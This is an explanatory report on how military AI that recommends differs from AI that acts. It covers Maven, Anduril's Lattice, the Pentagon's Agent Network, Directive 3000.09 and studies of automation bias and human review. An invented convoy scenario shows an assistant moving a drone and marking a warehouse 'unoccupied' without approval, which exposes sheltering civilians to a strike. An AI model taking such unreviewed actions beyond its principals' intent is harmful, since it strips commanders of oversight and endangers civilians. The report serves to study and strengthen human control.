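# Military AI that acts and military AI that recommends: how the risks differ

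## Decision support, AI agents and human control in the military

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, draft plans and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Some of these systems advise a person, and some carry out the next step themselves. For example, an AI model might mark a vehicle in a drone's video of a road as a probable missile launcher. Given that same result, one system might add the vehicle to a list of possible targets and do nothing more until an officer reads the list, while another might send a second drone to follow the vehicle without anyone approving the flight.

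The software that keeps the list is a decision support system, which gives a person information, rankings or options and leaves the next step to them. The software that sends the drone is an acting system, because its output changes something outside the software without further human action. A human checkpoint is a point where the process stops until a person approves, such as when the drone stays on the ground until an officer agrees to the flight.

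### From sensor data to ranked options

Commanders want decision support largely because their sensors record more than their staffs can look at. In 2022, for example, the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

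The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, helps users find targets and choose weapons to strike them. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a box, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons are in the area, along with each one's distance, fuel and time needed to strike, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and follows the result through the sensors.

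Maven counts as decision support here because a person makes the choice and gives the order. By then, however, the ranking has already strongly influenced that choice. If the model fails to mark a vehicle, the user never sees it as an option.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws, such as an aircraft's flight time, from predictions about people, such as what an enemy commander will do next. There is little data for predicting a commander's actions, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes. The two kinds of estimate can look equally certain on a screen. CSET also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can make this worse because they may produce false information that sounds confident, along with made-up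 reasons for it.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, sensors, messages or code. Most current agents combine a large language model with an ordinary computer program that passes text to the model and runs the tools.

Suppose an officer gives an agent the goal of keeping track of the suspected launcher. The program sends the model that goal and a description of each available tool: a search of past sightings, a road map, a message service and a form for requesting drone flights. The model replies with a plan and a first request, such as a search for earlier sightings of the vehicle. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. If the search shows that the vehicle has stopped twice at the same depot, the model may next request a map of the roads around it. If the search finds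 nothing, the model may revise its plan. This cycle of planning, acting and observing continues until the model reports that it has finished, the program reaches a limit or a person stops it.

The model in such a system does not retain earlier steps between calls, so the program stores them and supplies them again. The program can also keep notes in a file or database for use days later.

The model itself only produces text. Its request for a drone launches one because somebody has connected the request form to the launch system. If the form sent the request to an officer's queue instead, the agent could still plan and search databases just as well, but it could no longer move a drone by itself. Much of the difference between recommending and acting therefore lies in the connections and permissions around a model, which an engineer can change in an afternoon without changing the model.

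*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short survey for a Pentagon-sponsored research service, treats agency as a matter of degree. It borrows a definition from Shavit and colleagues, who describe agentic systems as ones that keep taking actions toward a goal over a long period, although nobody has specified their behaviour in advance. A system is more agentic if it has more complex goals and surroundings, adapts better and does more independently. Only independence bears directly on whether a person must approve what the system does, since a system could score high on the other factors and still only write reports.

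### Agents that only advise

An AI agent can also be a decision-support system if its work ends in advice to a person. For example, an agent may query several databases and revise its plan before giving an officer a set of options. Palantir has shown something similar in Maven, where an agent receives detections from drone sensors, returns an analysis and recommends next steps.

A military system can act without an AI agent. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, long before large language models existed.

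Commercial usage blurs these distinctions. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compared how leading technology firms and consultancies define agents and found seven features in use: autonomy, use of a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature that every definition required, and the firms disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI don't count chatbots as agents, while McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is already a rudimentary one.

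Confusion over the term "agentic" causes problems for buyers and testers. A military buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may receive either a chatbot or a system with more freedom to act than the buyer realised. Testers cannot settle on a standard if a simple script and a system that runs operations carry the same label. CSIS proposes that defence agencies classify each system by its role in the organisation's work, including whether it generates options, passes information along or executes decisions, what it may start by itself and what needs approval.

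Those questions distinguish the two vehicle systems, while the seven features might not, since both systems could perceive, plan and remember. CSIS gives another reason to look at the organisation as well as the software. It describes a hypothetical headquarters that installs a "simple planning assistant" and later discovers that its officers debate plans less than they used to and no longer know who is responsible for a bad one. The example shows how a system that only recommends could still do harm.

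### The kill chain and the operator's place in it

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The usual American version has six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage, and assess. An AI system that puts a vehicle on a list of possible targets carries out the first step or two, and a drone that then follows the vehicle carries out the third. Neither system has fired at anything, which is one reason "autonomous weapon" is too narrow a term for military AI.

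A person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. If that person is distracted for a minute, an in-the-loop system waits for approval, but an on-the-loop system keeps acting.

US policy on weapons does not use either phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which appeared before the latest revision, made the point that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, and its categories depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies it for engagement:

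- An autonomous weapon system, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype. It too can select and engage targets without further input, but its design allows operators to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

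Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

The semi-autonomous category is wider than its name suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, provided that the operator still decides which targets to select. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision, so an officer who clicks on a yellow box has made it whether they spent ten minutes with the video or two seconds. A general rule requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left this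 phrase flexible because the right level varies with the situation.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how advanced the technology is. The same hardware can therefore change category when the operator's role changes. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must decide on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

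The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. But a commander might send a swarm of drones against a formation that scatters before they arrive. Just Security doubts that the approval would still cover a search for each tank separately, and the directive does not settle the matter.

An unarmed drone that only follows a vehicle falls outside these categories because the Department of Defense excluded unarmed platforms from the directive. The White House ordered the department to review and update the directive in 2026.

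### What the US military uses and plans

Maven is the clearest example of a widely used decision-support system. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world, use it to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo that gives the system stable long-term funding.

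The US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times as many as CSIS thinks would have been possible before the system existed. DefenseScoop reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. These figures don't include an error rate, so they don't show how many of the targets were mistakes.

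Agents became a major part of official plans on 9 January, when the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Enterprise Agents is meant to develop ways to build and deploy agents quickly and securely for office work. Agent Network is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to test new ways of fighting with AI.

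The strategy also requires the forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It tells leaders they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It gives no estimate of either risk. It also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude had powered Maven's language functions, refused such terms because they would have removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

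Agent Network started on 25 June 2026 with three combatant commands (Pacific, Southern and European) and technology from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". It says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Lisbeth Perez reports in MeriTalk that work will begin with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the agents will recommend courses of action under human supervision.

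By this description, Agent Network is a set of agents inside a decision support system. The Pentagon's promise is specific about the two most important acts, selecting and striking targets, which define an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09. The announcement does not mention the smaller steps in between, such as redirecting a sensor or sending an alert to another unit. The phrase used in January, "kill chain execution", would ordinarily include the strike, and the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the project, also uses the phrase on its website.

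Elsewhere in the Pentagon, Google is supplying agents to automate routine jobs for a workforce of three million, at first on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official says that many defence offices are beginning to deploy agents, that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was not directly involved in Agent Network, so these remarks are evidence about the department in general.

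Suppose the model identifies the vehicle on the road as a probable missile launcher, but it is a water tanker. If the software can only list the vehicle for an officer to review, the officer may catch the mistake, miss it or never read that far. If the software can send a drone, the same mistake moves an aircraft before an officer has checked it, perhaps away from the road where the real launcher is. The drone's video may then go back to the same model as further evidence.

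## Deciding whether a command assistant recommends or acts

A command assistant is software that helps a headquarters run an operation. It may draft orders, request drone flights, send messages and update the digital map that units share. None of these jobs involves firing a weapon, so the Pentagon's weapons categories are little help in classifying them, and vendors can market them all as decision support. But some take effect before anyone in the headquarters has seen the result.

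Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does anything outside the system change without a further human step?
2. Will others rely on the output before anyone checks it?
3. What happens if nobody responds?
4. Can the reviewer see what the system left out?

Whether a command assistant has changed anything outside the system depends on where the system ends. The most useful boundary is around the software that produces the output, which leaves drones, other people's screens and shared databases outside. A vendor may instead count the drones and the shared map as parts of one product, but then almost nothing the software does counts as an outside change. With the narrower boundary, a request that turns a camera from one road to another changes something outside the system, while a search of reports the unit already holds does not.

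An assistant's output can also affect an operation without directly moving any equipment. Suppose an assistant posts an estimate that a bridge can carry tanks, and a neighbouring unit plans a crossing based on it, assuming that someone at headquarters has checked the figure. The tanks may be on their way by the time an engineer looks at it. The estimate would have had no effect if the assistant had left it in a draft folder.

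A good test of whether a human checkpoint exists is what happens when nobody responds to the assistant's request. If the assistant waits for approval, it is making a recommendation. If it goes ahead after 60 seconds unless someone objects, it is acting, with a chance for someone to veto the action. Waiting can leave people unprotected if nobody reads a warning, and countdowns are usually added because of pressure for speed. That may be a good reason to let a system act, but a system with such a countdown still counts as one that acts.

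Omissions are the hardest part of a recommendation to check. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, calls for every recommendation to include the chain of evidence behind it. This would help a reviewer spot a weak source, but it would help less with a report the software never opened or an option it dropped early, because neither appears in a list of the sources used.

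A command assistant acts if it changes something outside itself, if others rely on its output without checking it, or if its output takes effect unless someone objects. Omissions the user can't see don't change that classification, but they show how much of the decision the software has made before a person gets involved. The test doesn't measure danger, since an assistant that orders printer paper by itself counts as acting while one that recommends an air strike doesn't.

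### Orders

Suppose an assistant writes an order telling a battalion to reach a river crossing by dawn. If the assistant leaves the order for the commander's signature, the battalion stays where it is until the commander signs. If it sends the same order at 20:00 unless the commander stops it, drivers may be fuelling their trucks at 20:05 even though nobody at headquarters has read it.

A commander's approval of a plan does not cover everything in the orders that follow from it. In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, two US military fellows at Harvard, proposed that AI agents help staffs develop alternative plans and, once the commander has picked one, "produce and disseminate all downstream orders". They expect this to save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle.

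A command assistant begins to act when it sends the orders it has drafted. A commander who has chosen the northern crossing has not yet decided which company goes first, which road it takes or who gets fuel if there is too little. If the assistant writes and sends the orders, it makes those choices and no person checks them before the orders go out. A staff could still save much of the time by having the assistant write all the orders and an officer release them, but that officer would have many orders to read.

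The officer would also have to notice what is missing from the orders. If the artillery's orders omit that friendly troops will be near the crossing, each order may still look sensible by itself.

### Sensor tasking

Sensor tasking means telling a drone, radar or satellite where to look. Sending a drone to one road uses fuel and flying time that the unit may need later, and it leaves another place unwatched. People at a depot who see a drone circling overhead may also guess that someone is interested in it and move what they keep there.

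Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril, can either recommend or act. It connects sensors, drones and weapons from different makers and combines their data into one map. According to Anduril's description, summarised in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), Lattice can recommend sending a drone when incoming data are poor, and it can turn decisions into tasks for any connected asset, including weapon systems.

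According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a guide for software developers, each task is a data record with a description, an objective and the details needed to carry it out. As soon as a user or program creates a task, Lattice marks it as sent, and the recipient can act on it. The recipient, which Anduril calls a "taskable agent", may be a vehicle, a group of vehicles, another program or a person. This basic sequence has no approval step, so a unit that wants a human checkpoint has to add one before the task is created or at the recipient's end.

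The record also identifies the operator or the connected software that created the task. If an officer reads a recommendation to send a drone and then creates the task, Lattice has recommended the flight. If a connected program creates the task whenever a camera's picture becomes too poor, the drone receives the same instruction without a person creating the task.

Lattice sends a robot only the kinds of task on that robot's own list, such as investigating an area, according to Anduril's instructions for connecting robots. This built-in limit can stop software from giving a vehicle an unsuitable job, but it doesn't prevent a suitable job at a bad time, or one that takes the vehicle away from somewhere more important.

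Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on an agent built around a large language model, but expects armed forces to use such agents for this kind of work. They are attractive partly because they can switch sensors when one gives poor data and can choose when to consult a person. Older software follows programmed rules for consulting a person, such as a confidence level below which it must ask. An agent might proceed below that level because its stored notes show that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time. An inspector can read a fixed threshold in the settings, but would have to test the agent in many situations to learn when it asks.

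### Messages

A message takes effect when its recipient believes it. If a command assistant uses the headquarters account to send a platoon leader the message "suggest you hold west of the bridge", the platoon leader will probably hold, whatever the assistant's designers meant by "suggest". The platoon leader cannot tell from the text whether an officer wrote the message, approved it or never saw it.

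Allies may have even less information for judging a warning, because they often lack access to the data behind it. They may send their own aircraft in response. A detailed warning can also show them what the sender's sensors can detect, which the sender may have wanted to keep private.

A message to an opponent may be the assistant's most consequential action. For example, the crew of an approaching aircraft will treat a radio warning as the position of the force that sent it, and the warning can't be taken back. If the assistant repeats an unanswered warning in stronger terms, it has escalated the encounter without an officer's involvement.

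By the same test, asking a supply depot a routine question about spare tyres is also an action, but few commanders would want to approve every such question. Sensible permissions would therefore depend on who receives a message and what it is about, as well as on the assistant's ability to send messages.

### Edits to the shared picture

Armed forces call their shared map of an operation the common operational picture. In Lattice, it consists of records for things such as vessels, drones, detected signals and control zones. Anduril's *Entities overview* describes the picture's users as "human and machine consumers", so an edit may go directly to another program as well as appear on a screen.

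In Anduril's Lattice system, a user or a connected service can replace some of the values that sensors supply, according to a 2025 version of *Override entity components*. In its example, a surveillance tower reports an object of unknown status. Following the unit's procedures, an operator decides that the object is suspect and changes the label. Lattice sends the new label to every node in the network, and each node keeps it when new data about the object arrive. The tower's original data remain unchanged at the source.

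An assistant with the same permission could spread a "suspect" label just as widely before anyone reviewed its reasons. Anduril describes an override as a definitive statement by someone who is certain of the change. Other units would therefore have reason to trust a label set by override more than an ordinary sensor reading, even if the label began as a language model's guess.

Disagreements can also disappear from the record. If two nodes change the same label at the same time, Lattice keeps the last change, and it stores only the source of the latest change to each field. Suppose a patrol leader speaks to a driver and marks the vehicle as friendly, and a moment later an assistant marks it as suspect. Another officer who opens the record will see the new label and the assistant's identifier, but not that someone who had met the driver disagreed.

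An assistant that proposes the label to an operator without changing the shared record only recommends. Posting the label for everyone, marked "unreviewed", is a weaker precaution because another program may read the label and ignore the warning.

### What forces have and what they are still developing

The US Army is already fielding Lattice, mainly to share data. In June, after ten months of exercises with two divisions, the Army made Lattice and Palantir's Foundry part of the common data layer for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). NGC2 is a network meant to link the Army's sensors, weapons and applications.

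Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that III Armored Corps began receiving the basic layers of NGC2 in September. The new contract starts with $162.8 million, mostly to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. Munoz reports in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme* that the Army has also chosen Lattice to link the parts of a counter-drone system.

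A July test in the Mojave Desert suggests how far the Army still has to go. Leaders called it a success, but Lawrence describes soldiers cooling overheated equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and many of the drones they were learning to use were not connected to NGC2 at the time. Many of the applications are also still to come. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) names nine firms that will share $93.6 million over a year to build them, including Onebrief, which makes planning software.

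These contracts and exercises show that the Army is connecting its equipment, but not that software in any of these units sends drones somewhere without a person's approval. Anduril advertises decisions "at scales and speeds beyond human capacity", in a line Davidovic quotes, but that describes what the product could do rather than what a particular brigade has switched on.

Software that directs whole groups of unmanned vehicles is at an earlier stage. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, opened a contest for it with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into "machine execution". According to Breaking Defense (2026), the aim is to let any service member give the vehicles orders in plain English, without a specially trained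 pilot for each drone or robot boat.

Companies compete in rounds and drop out if they fail one. Those that succeed can move straight to further contracts. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme, but it will publish the results only when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The contest therefore shows what the Pentagon wants and is paying firms to demonstrate, but not yet that such a tool is in general use.

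With plain-language control, a person starts by giving an order. A sergeant might say, "Watch the northern road and stay clear of the village." The software still has to choose the vehicles and their routes, and decide how far from the village counts as "clear." The sergeant can approve those choices if the software displays them and waits, but if it launches the vehicles at once, the sergeant has approved only the original order and not the choices made to carry it out.

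Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group helps run the contest, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That is a demanding goal, but a system could meet it without giving the human a chance to refuse a flight. DIU's announcement does not specify a confirmation step before the vehicles move.

Much of the published work on staff agents that draft plans is still advocacy or design. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, recommends smaller headquarters in which agents combine intelligence and suggest actions, while officers check the suggestions and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office funded the report, and Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at the company Scale AI, so both have an interest in the idea.

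The Brazilian proposal is more cautious and has no prototype. Its agents may only suggest military countermeasures, and a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. But Braga and colleagues also want an agent to continuously update a summary of the current situation. If other units can read that summary before an officer checks it, the agent is already influencing operations, and the approval rule may not cover that influence.

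### An invented example: the convoy

Suppose a brigade has two drones. Drone A is following five trucks along a road, and drone B is watching a town further along it so that the brigade knows where civilians are. An intelligence officer asks the assistant to keep watch on the trucks. The assistant has permission to move both drones and edit the shared map. It can draft a strike option, but only the commander can order a strike.

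| Time | What happens | Action or recommendation | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The assistant searches old reports for the same trucks. | Neither, since nothing outside changes | The intelligence officer, in the search log |
| 13:10 | Dust hides the trucks from drone A, and the assistant moves drone B from the town to the convoy. | Action | Drone B's operator, and anyone watching the video of the town |
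| 13:12 | The assistant labels a warehouse in the town "unoccupied", based on drone B's last pass. | Action | Anyone who checks the age of the observation |
| 13:30 | Several families take shelter in the warehouse. | Not a step by the assistant | Nobody in the brigade, because drone B has left |
| 13:50 | The trucks park beside the warehouse, and the assistant drafts an option to strike them. | Recommendation | The commander and legal adviser, if they ask who last watched the entrance |

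At 13:50 the commander sees clear, live video of five trucks on an empty street. The map shows an unoccupied warehouse next to them. Drone B is back over the town because it followed the convoy there, but its camera cannot see the families, who are now indoors. If it had stayed over the town, it would have recorded them going in.

The commander still makes the only decision to use force, but two earlier actions that no one approved have replaced evidence the commander would have had with a misleading label. The drone operator saw the first action but had no reason to connect it with a strike 40 minutes later. The legal adviser knows about the strike but may not know that the drone left.

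Even with a checkpoint at 13:10, drone B might still have left the town. The trucks were the priority, and a sensible officer could have approved the move. But that officer would have known that the town was unwatched, and could have arranged another check of the warehouse before any strike.

The brigade could also have required the assistant to record what is lost with each move. The strike option would then have included a line such as "no view of the warehouse entrance from 13:10 to 13:50", which would have given the commander a reason to wait, even though drone B had moved without approval.

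### Staff officers already act for the commander

An experienced officer might object that staffs have always drafted orders, moved sensors and sent messages in the commander's name, often without asking first, and that no commander could run a brigade while personally approving every drone flight. This is a fair objection and a good reason not to require a signature for everything that counts as an action under the test.

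Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, goes further and argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, to find underpriced computer hardware, and directs them by military principles of clear intent and decentralised execution. But Nichols accepts that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for what it does in a position, so the commander must own every authority and risk.

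Commanders also know roughly what to expect from a trained officer. Someone who can plan a division's move can almost certainly read a map. The same inference is unsafe with AI models. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent's good record at drafting orders may therefore be weak evidence that it will notice that a town has lost its only drone.

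A human staff also has informal ways of noticing such things. The officer who moves drone B may sit beside the one counting civilians, and may have heard at lunch that a strike was likely. An assistant has only the information that its users and connected databases supply. It could do better than a tired officer if someone had told it that the civilian count was a priority, but in the example the request mentioned only the trucks.

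Software may keep better records than a staff that settles matters by telephone. A Lattice task can name the person or program that created it and, according to Anduril's *Create task*, the person or program the creator was acting for. In the convoy example, such a record could correctly show that the assistant moved drone B on behalf of the intelligence officer, but it would not show that the officer had never thought about the town.

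Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, doubt that such records alone can provide accountability, because tracing an output to its data does not show whether the action was justified. They call it "insubordination by algorithm" when a system goes beyond its commander's intent. The phrase does not fit the convoy case well, since the assistant did what the officer asked. If a human staff officer had moved the drone, the commander could ask the next morning why the trucks had seemed more important than the town, and could retrain or discipline that officer. With the assistant, the commander would have to ask who gave it permission to move both drones, and whether that person knew what the second one was for.

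## Measuring what human review catches

Whoever let the assistant move both drones also removed an officer's chance to stop it. The value of that chance depends on the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that human review stops. A headquarters that has never tested its reviewers can only guess their catch rate.

### A model with three numbers

Suppose a system makes n recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers stop a share c of the wrong ones. If the force carries out everything its reviewers approve, the number of wrong actions is:

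n × e × (1 − c)

With 1,000 recommendations and an error rate of 5%, the system produces 50 wrong ones. What happens next depends on the reviewers:

| Review | Wrong recommendations stopped | Wrong actions | Wrong actions added by removing the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of 80% | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Catch rate of 20% | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 50 | n/a |

Removing the strong checkpoint multiplies wrong actions by five, while removing the weak one increases them by a quarter. A weak checkpoint therefore gives little reason to feel safe with a system that only recommends. Its weakness is still a poor argument for letting the system act alone, since 40 wrong actions may already be too many and better reviewers could stop most of them.

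Reviewers tend to relax as a machine improves, but the formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, catch 40% of them instead of 80%. The number of wrong actions rises from 10 to 12 per 1,000 recommendations. Some evidence supports this effect. A 2016 review, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

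Reviewers can also have a high average catch rate while missing the errors that matter most. If they correct 40 mistyped map references but miss 10 misidentified vehicles, their catch rate is 80%. The formula also counts only mistakes in what the system puts forward, so it excludes anything the system leaves out.

### When the reviewer and the machine share a source

Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from one out-of-date database, which still lists several clinics as army depots. The reviewers look up each target in the same database, see that it agrees with the machine, and approve. Even if they catch 80% of the other 30 errors, 26 wrong actions follow. The overall catch rate drops to 48%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

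A second reviewer would help much less than usual with the bad database, because both people look up the same entries. If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 2 of 50 errors would get past both, compared with about 21 when they rely on the bad database. Calling someone who has recently seen the building would help more than adding a third reviewer.

This problem already occurs with ordinary AI agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of web-browsing agents, one participant complained that an agent's citations let people check its answer only by following the path the agent had taken. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that outdated data can directly influence decisions about using force while a human remains formally in control.

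### Help with analysis and help with choosing

Much of the older research on automation concerns flying, air traffic control and industrial plants, but it bears directly on the difference between recommending and acting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis divided a machine's help into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it helped at later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

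Performance was better with more automation as long as the machine worked. The average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that every step up in automation improved performance and −1 means that every step worsened it. When the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34.

The contrast was sharper in six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing or carrying out an action. In those experiments, the correlations were 0.68 in normal use and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured a breakdown.

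If the pattern holds, automation does some of its harm even when a system can only recommend. A system that ranks strike options already makes part of the choice for its user. Working out the options keeps a person familiar with the situation, which helps when the machine fails. A user who is given a ranked list may lose that familiarity, even while still making the final decision.

Leaving the decision to release weapons with a human may still preserve some attention. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) describes a simulation in which the computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than under full automation.

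A reviewer at a checkpoint has to notice when a working machine has given a plausible wrong answer, which is different from taking over from a machine that has stopped. More recent experiments test the reviewer's task more directly.

### Following wrong advice about targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After practice, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

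People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake, so these rates measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often people caught the AI's errors.

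In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

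This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the cadets caught 92% of the AI's errors, because some had chosen the same wrong answer before they saw the advice and had no reason to switch. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, which is close to chance. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not show that military training caused it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

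In a harsher test at the University of California, Merced, participants looked at simulated drone images, decided whether they showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire. Before making a final choice, they received advice from a robot that was unreliable by design. According to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices were right only about 50% of the time. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants had first seen pictures of civilians and of the devastation left by a drone strike, and their interviews suggest that they took the decisions seriously.

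### Checking the work of AI agents

In aircraft recognition, a reviewer judges a single picture in seconds, but reviewing an AI agent may mean judging many steps of work that would have taken a person hours.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault that the automatic checks did not expose. One program, for instance, failed to subtract refunds from a bill. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

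Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. Most people who missed a fault had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required test, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they misread it.

The most common failure was therefore a check that could not have exposed the mistake. For example, an officer might replay the video that led the model to misidentify a water tanker as a launcher. It would be better to ask whether anyone has seen the vehicle deliver water.

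People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a commander will learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

The kind of fault also mattered a lot. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden faults in one task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. Vigilance seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of that drop is very uncertain.

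Better explanations may not solve the problem. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge answers from an agent built on GPT-5, half of which were wrong. Each person judged some answers using the agent's ordinary log and others using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

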